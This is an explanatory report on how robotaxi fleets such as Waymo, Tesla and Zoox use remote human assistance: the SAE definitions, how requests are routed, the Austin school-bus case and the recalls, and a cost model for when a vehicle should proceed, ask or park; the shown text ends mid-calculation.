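# Remote assistance in robotaxi fleets as a model for robot escalation

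## What remote assistance is and how a request works

Remote assistance is help that a person gives a driverless vehicle from a distance while the vehicle's software keeps driving. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, use it when their software cannot resolve a situation, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones or a truck that fills a narrow street. The vehicle sends a request to a remote agent (also called an advisor, operator or fleet response specialist). The agent looks at the scene through the vehicle's cameras and replies, and the vehicle continues. The exchange typically takes seconds.

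A robotaxi may need this help when it finds no path that it can drive with confidence. It may also need help when the road ahead is physically open but a traffic rule might forbid the car to proceed, such as the duty to wait for a school bus that is loading children. Other machines also face decisions that they cannot, or are not allowed to, make alone. Robotaxi fleets are a good place to study how to hand over such decisions, because they face this problem daily on public roads and investigators have documented some of the failures.

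### The companies and the Markey inquiry

Most of the evidence comes from two companies. Kyle Vogt and Dan Kan founded Cruise in San Francisco in 2013, and General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016. In June 2022, Cruise received California's first permit to charge for driverless rides. It stopped driverless service nationwide in October 2023, after a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. GM stopped funding Cruise in December 2024.

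Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the largest American operator. In February 2026 it had 3,000 vehicles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to the company's own post, *Advice, not control* (2026). By the autumn it had about 4,000 vehicles in 15 cities and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, which relays reporting by Semafor and InsideEVs. The current number of rides is less certain. Waymo announced 500,000 paid rides a week in late March 2026 and was still saying "over half a million" on 17 November, though its weekly driverless mileage had risen by about half since the spring, as the forecasting site FutureSearch notes. The best official count covers only California, where Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data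 cited in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

Much of what is publicly known about remote assistance comes from a single inquiry. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent letters with 14 questions each to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). On 31 March he released a report on their answers, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), and urged federal safety officials to investigate.

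The questions covered what the agents are allowed to do, where they work, how they are trained, how often help is requested, how long the connection delay is, and what happens when the connection fails. Markey's staff then sent follow-up questions. The senator's office published the seven replies in one file, which opens with the letter from the driverless-truck company Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The companies were describing their own systems to a critic in Congress, and all seven declined to disclose how often their agents step in. The letters are therefore good evidence of how each company designed its system, but much weaker evidence of how well it works.

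### Where assistance ends and driving begins

The industry takes its vocabulary from J3016, a standard of the engineering society SAE International. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) sets out the terms of the standard's 2021 edition. The dynamic driving task includes detecting objects and events and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, controlling steering and speed, and signalling with lights. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs this whole task. SAE grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and an ADS belongs to Level 3 or above. A Level 3 system may rely on a person who stands ready to take over. Driverless taxis belong to Levels 4 and 5, where the ADS must also handle its own failures and bring the vehicle to a stop without human help.

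J3016 defines remote assistance as "event-driven provision, by a remotely located human, of information" that lets a trip continue when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS performs the driving task throughout, so the human does not have to respond in real time. Remote driving, by contrast, is "real-time performance of part or all" of the driving task by a remote human.

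SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), illustrates the difference with a passing manoeuvre. In remote driving, a person in the operations centre watches the vehicle's cameras and steers it past with a joystick, whereas in remote assistance the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the pass itself. The magazine classifies the remotely driven vehicle as Level 3, while Bogdoll and colleagues say a Level 4 vehicle drops to Level 1 or 2 when it needs a remote driver. Both treat remote assistance as compatible with Level 4. A company that wants to call its cars fully autonomous therefore has a reason to limit its agents to remote assistance, or at least to describe their work that way.

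Whether the human can overrule the ADS is a more practical test of remote driving than whether they have a joystick. The British standards body BSI (2023) gives a remote driver that authority, and excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. If the ADS detects an obstacle but the human believes the way is clear, the human can move the car under remote driving but not under remote assistance. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group within SAE's family of organisations, likewise describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations, without direct control of the vehicle (AVSC, 2023).

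The line between remote assistance and remote driving is not always clear in practice. Markey wrote in his letters to the companies that it can be hard to tell operating a vehicle from issuing specific directives to its ADS. Bogdoll and colleagues also found a problem in the standard. A human who identifies an object for the vehicle is doing part of the detection work, and detection belongs to the driving task that the ADS must perform alone. They counted such help as assistance but conceded that its status is unclear. Answering "which lane do these cones close?" is an ordinary example of such help. Company practice differs too, and Tesla allows its agents to drive a car remotely at low speed as a last resort. Press accounts add to the confusion. UA.News writes that Waymo operators "remotely control" cars in difficulty, which Waymo denies.

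When an ADS cannot continue, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as "a stable, stopped condition". Despite the name, a car can meet this definition while stopped in a live traffic lane, where it may hold up a fire engine or be hit from behind. San Francisco complained to a state regulator in January 2023 that Cruise's cars were making unplanned stops in travel lanes and obstructing traffic and transit. Waymo has built a tool for moving a stopped car fully onto the shoulder from the adjacent lane of a fast road, which it would have no reason to build if every stop ended in a good place. By February 2026 it had used the tool only in training, according to its reply to Markey.

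Remote assistance depends heavily on this stop, because an agent can take several seconds to answer only if the vehicle can keep itself reasonably safe in the meantime. Markey's report objects that the companies take this ability for granted, and warns that a slow answer could lead to tragedy if a car needed human guidance just to get out of danger. The objection is logically sound, but the companies' letters do not establish how often such a case arises.

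### One request from start to finish

A robotaxi might turn into a street where cones and a truck block its lane. If its ADS can't find a path it can use with confidence, the car slows or stops and sends a request. According to Motional's letter, its cars first come to a safe stop, then send a description of the situation and a proposed plan. Waymo's cars may ask sooner, and sometimes ask even when the ADS could confidently proceed on its own. Such a request is a confirmation check, in which the vehicle asks a human only to confirm the plan it already has.

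Software then assigns the request to a person. Waymo's agents wait in a common pool, and the system matches each request with a free agent certified for that type of question. Tesla's agents likewise cannot connect to a car at will. Waymo says its agents do not watch vehicles between requests. Markey had compared them to aircraft dispatchers, but Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison in the company's reply because dispatchers follow a flight for its whole duration. Zoox says its staff do monitor the fleet but stay out of the driving until a vehicle requests help. Waymo's arrangement needs fewer people, but if a car fails to detect that it is in difficulty, it sends no request and no agent is watching who might notice.

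The agent now has to understand a street that may be hundreds or thousands of miles away. According to Waymo's 2024 explainer *Fleet response*, its agents see live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. Zoox's tool also shows the vehicle's planned next move. This matters for a confirmation check, because the agent has to judge the plan as well as the scene.

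Meanwhile, the car keeps updating its sensor data and working on the problem. If the truck drives away, the car can leave without waiting for a reply. Waymo told Markey that its ADS resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. That may well be true, but it is hard to interpret without the number of requests, which Waymo withheld. A high share of self-resolved requests could come from a capable ADS, or from one that often requests help with problems that would clear up within seconds. Either way, a count of requests overstates how often a human changed what a vehicle did.

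If the lane stays blocked, the agent answers. The answer can range from a fact about the cones to a suggested path around the truck. In one of Waymo's illustrations, a car has to clear a narrow street for a truck, and the agent guides it into a private driveway, where Waymo's cars do not normally go. This example is fairly representative of what the human adds. The ADS could already steer into a driveway, but it needed the agent's guidance to treat this one as acceptable at that moment.

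The ADS then compares the answer with what its sensors detect when it is about to act. It may follow the suggestion, delay it or reject it, and a car that is still stuck can send another request. In one session shown in a Waymo video, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter the proposed path. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the agent suggests that it rejoin the road, and it does so.

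All seven companies assured Markey that this check would stop a vehicle from following dangerous advice. But Markey's report cites a case from a federal investigation where a Waymo car relied on wrong information from an agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The check may be much better at catching an obstacle in the path than a mistake about a rule, because the car's sensors can detect a cyclist but may not show that an agent has misjudged a legal duty.

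After answering, the agent releases the car and returns to the pool. Waymo says the average time from request to answer, including transmission and the agent's thinking, is "a matter of seconds". Some requests may take much longer than the average, and Waymo gave no figure for the slowest.

### The people behind the vehicle

Escalation means passing a decision from the machine to a human, or from one human to another with more authority or better means of handling it. A robotaxi company needs several layers of people because the first person who answers can't resolve every request.

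At Waymo, remote agents handle routine requests, from checking whether a car is occupied or dirty to suggesting paths around obstacles. Collisions require different skills, so Waymo assigns them to its Event Response Team, a specialist group of its most senior agents, based entirely in the United States. The team talks to the police and the passenger, arranges towing and gathers the data that regulators require.

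Neither group can physically move a disabled car out of an intersection, so a company also needs field crews. Waymo sends its Roadside Assistance staff to manually retrieve a vehicle that cannot resume driving by itself, and Motional may dispatch nearby support staff while the car waits in its minimal risk condition. These crews have to travel to the car, so they can take far longer to resolve a problem that an agent could resolve in seconds.

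Supervisors and incident managers make up the remaining layer, and their decisions can affect many vehicles at once. Motional keeps supervisors on site with its agents to take the cases that agents escalate. Zoox told Markey in its letter that it tracks its agents' workload across its centres and, when the load grows too high, can bring in more agents, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis in service.

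Some decisions go higher still, to senior management and the regulator. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day as the ban (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban will stand until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the deficiencies.

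## Deciding when a vehicle should ask for help

Remote agents can help only with problems that reach them, and the vehicle's software largely determines which ones do. If it requests help too rarely, the car makes mistakes that a person might have caught, but too many requests make agents fall behind and leave cars waiting in the road. According to Markey's report, agents step in when a vehicle "either cannot proceed or is unsure how to proceed", though in practice the triggers are more varied.

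### What prompts a request

The simplest trigger is a blocked path. Motional told Markey in a letter that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% now, after the company improved lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres. Motional gave no totals, but if the number of obstacle requests had stayed level, all other requests would have had to grow about 140-fold. The cars therefore probably got much better at driving around obstacles.

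Sometimes the car has room to move but can't interpret what its sensors detect. Cruise's cars asked for help identifying objects, and Waymo has published an illustration of an agent giving a car context about an active emergency vehicle.

A car may also perceive a scene well enough but be unable to determine whether a traffic rule applies. In a January 2026 case in Austin, Texas, cited in Markey's report, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked its remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered no. Texas drivers must stay stopped while a bus displays its stop signals, so the car needed the answer about the lights and stop arms to determine whether it could legally proceed. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, gives the details in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student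 Passengers* (2026).

Sometimes the car knows that a rule applies but can proceed only by setting it aside. For example, a delivery van might block the lane next to a solid centre line. An agent who lets the car cross the line is giving it permission rather than information, such as what a signal shows. The company therefore has to decide in advance which rules its agents may set aside, and when.

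There is little public evidence on how companies handle this. None of the seven letters to Markey describes an agent letting a car cross a solid line. May Mobility comes closest, since its agents can approve driving choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated system in which a remote operator adjusts the constraints on the car's planner, so that the planner can generate paths outside the conditions it was designed for. This ability was added to an existing driving system without modifying its original components. The two simulated use cases show that the permission is technically feasible, but they don't show that people would grant it wisely.

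A vehicle should also ask for help after a collision. Waymo designs its collision alerts to reach an operator in about 100 milliseconds, so that a person can confirm what happened. After one of its cars struck a student in Santa Monica and stopped in the traffic lane, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student had minor injuries. The main question after a collision is whether the car should move, because moving can injure someone its sensors have missed. This happened in 2023, when a Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

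Finally, a confirmation check can concern any of these situations, from a blocked lane to a dark traffic signal.

### Asking early

Under the SAE definition, remote assistance is for situations that the ADS "cannot manage". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) questions this wording because a situation the system can't manage could already involve unreasonable risk. It is safer for the car to ask for help while it can still handle the situation, at least by stopping.

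A Cruise spokesperson told CNBC that the company's car often requests remote assistance "before it is certain it will need help", for example when construction blocks its intended path, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. The earlier *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) uses the term "look-ahead assistance" for a similar arrangement, in which the car sends its current state to the centre as it approaches a situation it is uncertain about.

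Asking early reduces waiting. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second detects a confusing set of cones 100 metres ahead, and an answer takes eight seconds (these numbers are invented). If the car asks immediately, the answer arrives two seconds before the car reaches the cones, so it may not need to stop. If it asks only once it is stuck at the cones, the passenger and the traffic behind wait the full eight seconds.

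Asking early produces more requests, because some of the problems would have gone away without help. If only 40% of early requests are necessary, the centre receives two and a half requests for every necessary one. Software can cancel a request once the car has solved the problem, and most of Waymo's requests end without an answer. But an agent who has already started studying the scene has lost that time.

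Cruise averaged one session every four to five miles, but did not specify in its statement how many were early requests. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, saw little financial benefit in reducing assistance much further, especially since he found human review useful. That is reasonable for a company with enough agents, but in a large fleet on a busy night, the same policy could make cars that are already stuck wait longer.

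Early answers can also go out of date. Cones and parked trucks will probably still be there when the car arrives, so it makes sense to ask about them from a distance. Asking early about a school bus makes less sense, because the driver may extend the stop arms after the agent has replied.

### Confirmation checks as a design choice

Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop without help, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm. *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that Waymo introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment.

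This was a sensible choice for a small fleet. A few agents can answer every check quickly, and engineers can learn from the answers how often people disagree with the car's plan. Motional says the plans its agents review can become training data, which it expects to reduce the need for assistance.

The policy is harder to sustain as the fleet grows, partly because cars with the same software tend to ask for help in the same situations. When a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars sent so many confirmation requests that responses were slow, which added to the congestion. Waymo is now giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This is an improvement if it makes the cars less likely to be wrong, but if they only ask for help less often, the change reduces delays and adds risk.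 Waymo has published no error rates that would show which is happening.

A company could retire each type of check once it has enough evidence that the car's plans are right. After *n* independent trials without an error, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so a run of 750 correct plans would support an error rate below about 0.4%. Reviewers would have to judge those plans from recordings, with more time than the live agents had, because the agents' own mistakes would otherwise distort the count. The company would also learn little from ordinary evenings about a citywide blackout, when conditions are different and one misunderstanding could affect many cars.

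### Proceed, ask or park

When a car's software can't resolve a situation with confidence, the car can proceed on its own reading of the scene, ask a human, or park and stay parked. The choice depends on the expected loss from each option.

Let *p* be the chance that the car's own reading is wrong, and *q* the chance that the reading is still wrong after a human answers. *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong reading. *W* is the loss from waiting for an answer, including the delay to passengers and other traffic and any danger from standing still. *K* is the loss from parking. *L*, *W* and *K* are in the same units.

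Proceeding has an expected cost of *pL*, and asking has an expected cost of *W + qL*. Asking is therefore better than proceeding when

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *W*.

The left side is the average loss that the human's answer prevents, and the right side is the cost of getting that answer. In an invented example, *p* is 1%, *q* is 0.2%, *L* is 10,000 and *K* is 150.

| Option | Expected cost | Short queue (*W* = 20) | Long queue (*W* = 200) |
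|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | *pL* | 100 | 100 |
| Ask | *W + qL* | 40 | 220 |
| Park | *K* | 150 | 150 |

With a short queue, asking prevents an expected loss of 80 but adds a loss of 20, so the car should ask. With a long queue, asking adds a loss of 200, so proceeding becomes the option with the lowest loss, even though the road and the car's chance of being wrong haven't changed.

By the same inequality, a car should start asking for help when its doubt reaches *p* = *q* + *W/L*. In the example, this threshold is 0.4% with a short queue and 2.2% with a long one, so a fleet that follows the formula will tolerate more than five times as much doubt when its agents are busy.

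In a real fleet, *W* also varies between requests. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) describes a control centre whose software assesses each request for urgency and other characteristics before it joins the queue, which would keep *W* lower for urgent cases. Each request also lengthens the wait for the cars behind it, so a car that accounts only for its own wait will ask more often than is best for the whole fleet.

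Parking often only postpones the need for a human. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a qualified person outside the vehicle has to find out why it stopped, then either return it to traffic or arrange its removal. That person relies mainly on the car's own sensors, so if the car parked because it had a poor view of the scene, they may have a poor view too.

### When asking makes things worse

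If *q* is greater than *p*, asking increases the risk even when the answer arrives instantly. Suppose the car has a 0.1% chance of being wrong on its own and a 0.2% chance after a human answers. With *L* still at 10,000, each request adds 10 units of expected loss, not counting any loss from the wait.

Confirmation checks are especially prone to this problem, because the car already has a plan and may well be right. The agent sees the street only through cameras and may answer within seconds. In the Austin case, the car had correctly stopped for the bus, then drove on because of the agent's answer. One wrong answer does not prove that agents are generally worse than the software at recognising school buses, especially as a software fault had contributed to earlier illegal passes. But it shows that a company can't assume *q* is smaller than *p* and has to measure both for each type of question,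 since people may be very good at reading cones and much worse at spotting a bus's signals on a screen.

### Measuring the car's own doubt

The calculation also assumes that the car has a reasonable estimate of *p*. Much of the recent research on remote assistance starts with a vehicle that already needs help. *Guiding, not Driving* and Le Large and colleagues both study how a person could assist a vehicle that can't find a solution. The closest work on when to ask for help is a few years old and deals with other kinds of robot.

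*PATO* (2022) uses two measures of uncertainty to decide when a robot arm should ask for help. The first is how much several trained models disagree about the next action, with high disagreement indicating an unfamiliar situation. The second is how uncertain the robot is about which of several reasonable tasks to do. If either measure exceeds its threshold, the robot stops and asks. *PATO* set the thresholds by plotting both measures over about five recorded trajectories, and found this simple method sufficient. A robotaxi company would need far more data, because it has to set thresholds for rare events with serious consequences.

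*Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) instead leaves a simulated robot's navigation program unchanged and trains a separate program to choose at each step between proceeding and asking. Training rewarded success and penalised unnecessary human help, and that penalty plays much the same role as *W*. The navigation program alone succeeded only 52.3% of the time, so the second program had many failures to learn from. A robotaxi makes serious mistakes much less often, which makes it harder to learn which situations precede them.

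Neither method fully solves the problem of a car that is confidently wrong. If several models have learned the same mistake, their outputs will match and the car won't ask for help.

### Why safety-critical rules need a fixed bar

The formula can justify driving on when the queue for remote help is long, which is unacceptable for some rules. The duty to stop for a school bus doesn't depend on how busy the remote agents are. While a car is unsure whether a rule like this applies, the company should allow it only to ask for help or park.

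In the invented example, the car would ask if *W* was below 130 and park if it was higher. With the long queue, it would park at a cost of 150, although proceeding had an expected cost of only 100, so the bar would add 50 to the cost.

That drawback is worth accepting mainly because the inputs are so uncertain. If the true value of *p* were 1.5% instead of 1%, the expected loss from proceeding would equal that from parking, and at 3% it would be twice as large. A car's estimate of its own reliability can easily be off by that much in a rare situation. *L* is also hard to set when the possible loss is a child's life, and a company under pressure to keep traffic moving may be tempted to set it low.

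Parking is a practical alternative in many of these cases. A car facing a loading school bus need only wait until the bus retracts its stop arms. Similarly, an Aurora truck that gets no answer on a freeway should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the road, according to Interiano. At a dark traffic signal, however, a car that stays put may block the intersection, and the four-way-stop rule already gives it a careful way through. A fixed bar therefore suits rules where waiting is fairly safe and a wrong move could be very harmful.

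The bar still depends on the car detecting that a rule may apply. If the software classifies a school bus as an ordinary parked bus with high confidence, the bar never takes effect. If the software treats every large yellow vehicle as a possible school bus, the car will make many pointless stops. The company has to choose a threshold for this first step, and it can choose a cautious one.

### How each mistake appears on the road

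When vehicles ask for help too often, agents take longer to respond and spend their shifts approving plans that were already right. The problem can go unnoticed while traffic is normal, because the agents have enough spare time to handle the extra requests.

Needless or badly placed stops are more visible to the public. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from news reports, hearings and city records. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance until emergency workers steered it away. The collection can't show how often such stops happen, and it doesn't record whether each car had asked for help first.

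The most dangerous mistake a vehicle can make is to act confidently when it should ask for help. Texas officials reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times between the start of the school year and the company's December 2025 recall, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo found a software problem that contributed to cases where a car slowed or stopped for a bus and then kept going, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company had updated the software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. The January case, in which the car asked for help and got a wrong answer, happened two months after that update.

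Waymo issued another recall in November 2026, covering closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. According to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a Waymo car had tried earlier that month to get around highway patrol vehicles that were running a rolling roadblock, weaving slowly across all the lanes so that nobody could pass. Hogan does not say whether the car contacted an agent. A human driver who had never seen such a roadblock would probably have slowed down and stayed behind the police, which is also a sensible default for a car waiting for an answer.

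When a car acts without asking for help, the request log has no record of it. In Austin, the school district reported the illegal passes, and the bus in the January case carried cameras that record vehicles failing to stop. An operator that reviews only its remote assistance sessions will miss such cases, so it also needs to search its ordinary driving records for moments when a car should have asked for help and didn't.

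## Framing the question and checking the human's answer

When a car requests help, the agent may reply with a single word or, at Tesla, briefly drive the car by remote control. For nearly all responses between these extremes, the companies rely on the ADS to reject unsafe advice. This safeguard is weakest when the agent supplies a fact, even though that seems like the smallest intervention.

### Forms of guidance

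According to Waymo, an agent can influence a car's path by indicating that a lane is closed, requesting that the car use a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, proposing a path. Including factual answers, the weakest form of assistance, and remote driving, the strongest, there are five forms.

| Form | What the human decides | What the ADS can still check or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a factual question | What something in the scene is or means | Whether the answer fits its own reading of the scene, if it has one |
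| Marking a lane closed | Which part of the road is unavailable | Whether another lane is open and safe to enter |
| Requesting a lane | Where on the road the car should be | Whether there is a gap, and when to move |
| Proposing a path | The route through the scene | Obstacles, timing and speed, and whether to follow the path at all |
| Remote driving | Steering, speed and braking | Preset limits, such as a top speed |

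An agent who tells a car which lane is closed by cones does not tell it how to move. The ADS plans the manoeuvre itself, but it relies on the agent's answer. If the agent names the wrong lane, the ADS may steer smoothly and carefully into the closed one, and it will discover the mistake only if it detects workers, equipment or more cones ahead.

A reply that reopens a lane deserves far more checking than one that marks it closed, though both may take a single click. Marking a lane closed removes an option, so a mistake usually delays the car, which waits or takes a longer route. Reopening a lane that the car had treated as closed restores an option, and a mistake can put the car among road workers.

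A lane request leaves the ADS more to do. Motional's letter to Markey describes a car held up in a crowded pick-up area, where an agent can suggest two lane changes in a row so that the car can reach the outer lane rather than wait for traffic to clear. The agent picks the lane, but the ADS has to find a gap and can abandon the lane change if there isn't one.

A proposed path gives the agent even more say over where the car goes, but the ADS is well placed to check it because the car's sensors can detect objects in the path. Motional says its ADS will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path. A clear path can still be illegal, for instance if it goes through a street that the police have closed.

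When an agent only approves a plan the vehicle proposed, the agent is the only independent reviewer. The ADS's check adds little because the same software generated the plan and found it acceptable enough to propose.

The table ranks the forms by how much control they give the agent, which is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong reply can do.

### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla's agents have the widest powers that any of the seven companies described. They can change a car's destination, reboot its systems and nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. They can also drive it, which Tesla describes in its letter as a last resort. An agent can take over only if the ADS grants access and the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though elsewhere in the letter Tesla says the car must be stationary. The system caps the speed at 10 mph, and it checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health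 before accepting a command.

Tesla lets remote agents drive so that a car stuck in a bad position can move at once instead of waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. But during the drive, the agent's judgement replaces much of the ADS's. Tesla listed limits on speed and acceleration, but did not tell Markey whether the ADS would still brake for a pedestrian the agent had not seen. At 10 mph, an agent who notices someone one second late has already driven about 4.5 metres, roughly a car's length.

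The other companies told Markey that their agents do not drive vehicles remotely. Waymo's tool for getting a stopped car onto the shoulder comes close to remote driving, though Waymo does not count it as such. A specially trained agent prompts the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Under the British standard, the classification depends on whether the agent could move the car when the ADS detects an obstacle, and Waymo does not specify this in its description.

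### The promise to refuse bad advice

Waymo told Markey that its automated driving system can "reject [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate". Zoox went further, writing that even if an agent's picture of the scene were out of date, its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". According to Interiano, Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only if and when they can find a safe way to do so.

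Unlike Waymo's sentence, which describes an ability, Zoox's guarantees a result. A robotaxi can meet that guarantee only if it has its own information about the actual situation. It may lack that information when it has requested help because its software could not resolve the situation.

Waymo says in its letter that it designs the ADS to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe in real-time conditions, and that it validates this in every software release. This doesn't cover an answer to a question about a bus, which is not a path suggestion. Elsewhere in the letter, Waymo claims that the ADS can refuse any guidance it judges unsafe. But none of the seven companies told Markey how often its vehicles refuse advice, or how often they follow advice they should have refused.

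### The Austin school bus

In the Austin case of January 2026, the safeguard did not prevent a violation. The NTSB reports that a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended on the driver's side. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider, so oncoming drivers also had to stop. The speed limit was 35 mph, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

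An empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed in all, and nobody was hurt.

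It is not publicly known why the agent got it wrong. Markey asks in his report whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Delay seems an unlikely explanation, since Waymo's median one-way latency to its American centres is a fraction of a second and the stop arms were still out when the car moved. The agent may have assumed that the bus wasn't loading because other cars were driving past it, though this is speculation. That would be a bad assumption in Austin, where human drivers had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year, according to a statement by Waymo's safety chief in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

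The NTSB published this account on 3 March 2026 as preliminary information. It has not yet determined the probable cause, and it intends to issue safety recommendations. CBS News reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027 at the earliest.

### The recall and the later violations

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, a month before the Austin case. It explained the defect in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator, which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

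Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the automated driving system predicts what other road users will do. As a result, some cars that were stopping for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect. Between 5 and 17 November, it installed new software that ranks staying stopped for a loading bus above clearing the road.

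This account does not mention remote agents, but one was involved in the January case. The new software keeps the car stopped when a school bus has its signals on. The agent's "No" denied that the signals were on, so the new rule may never have applied. A company can fix the software's logic and still let one human reply turn off the same rule.

Violations continued after the repair. Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, but the school district, Austin ISD, complained that five of the 19 violations it had recorded by then came after that letter. Some of those cars may not yet have had the new software, since Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. That cannot explain the later violations, which brought the district's count to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.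 Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. Both districts asked Waymo not to offer rides while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and the company refused in Austin.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Opening a recall query does not mean NHTSA has found that the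 repair failed. The most useful result for judging remote assistance would be the number of later incidents in which an agent had replied. So far, the NTSB has described a reply in only one of them.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman disputes Waymo's claim that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. He estimates that their record is perhaps ten times worse, based on what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis. A fair comparison needs the number of loading buses that Waymo's cars met in Austin, but the company's public statement gave only a national figure of "thousands" of encounters a week. Koopman's other complaint, that by his count two fixes have failed, is harder to answer, and he asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company announces that a problem is solved.

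### Why the check did not help

The automated driving system (ADS) may have worked as its designers intended. Waymo treats its system boundaries and incident logs as confidential, so what follows is an inference from the sequence of events.

A car may pass a school bus only if the road ahead is clear and no rule requires it to wait. The sensors can check directly whether the road is clear, and nobody was hit. Whether the car must wait depends on whether the bus is displaying its signals, which is what the car had asked the human. Once the software accepted "No", it no longer applied the rule and had no reason to keep the car waiting. When a human's answer supplies the fact on which a rule depends, the ADS can check that answer only against its own perception of the same fact, and only if its designers let that perception override the answer.

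The software may instead have kept its own estimate and given the agent's answer more weight. Its reading of the bus may even have changed at about the same moment for unrelated reasons. But the car had stopped before any of the other vehicles did, which suggests that it initially detected something that looked like a loading bus.

Letting the human's answer prevail is generally defensible. The car requests help because its software is uncertain, and the request would be pointless if the car could reject every reply because of that same uncertainty. Cars would wait indefinitely behind empty buses parked outside a depot. Whether the car can reject an answer therefore has to depend on how strong its own evidence is and on what happens if the human is wrong.

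A small calculation shows how the two could be combined. Suppose an agent answers wrongly with probability *e*, whether or not the signals are on. By Bayes' rule, a "no" from the agent changes the odds that the signals are on as follows:

odds after = odds before × *e* / (1 − *e*).

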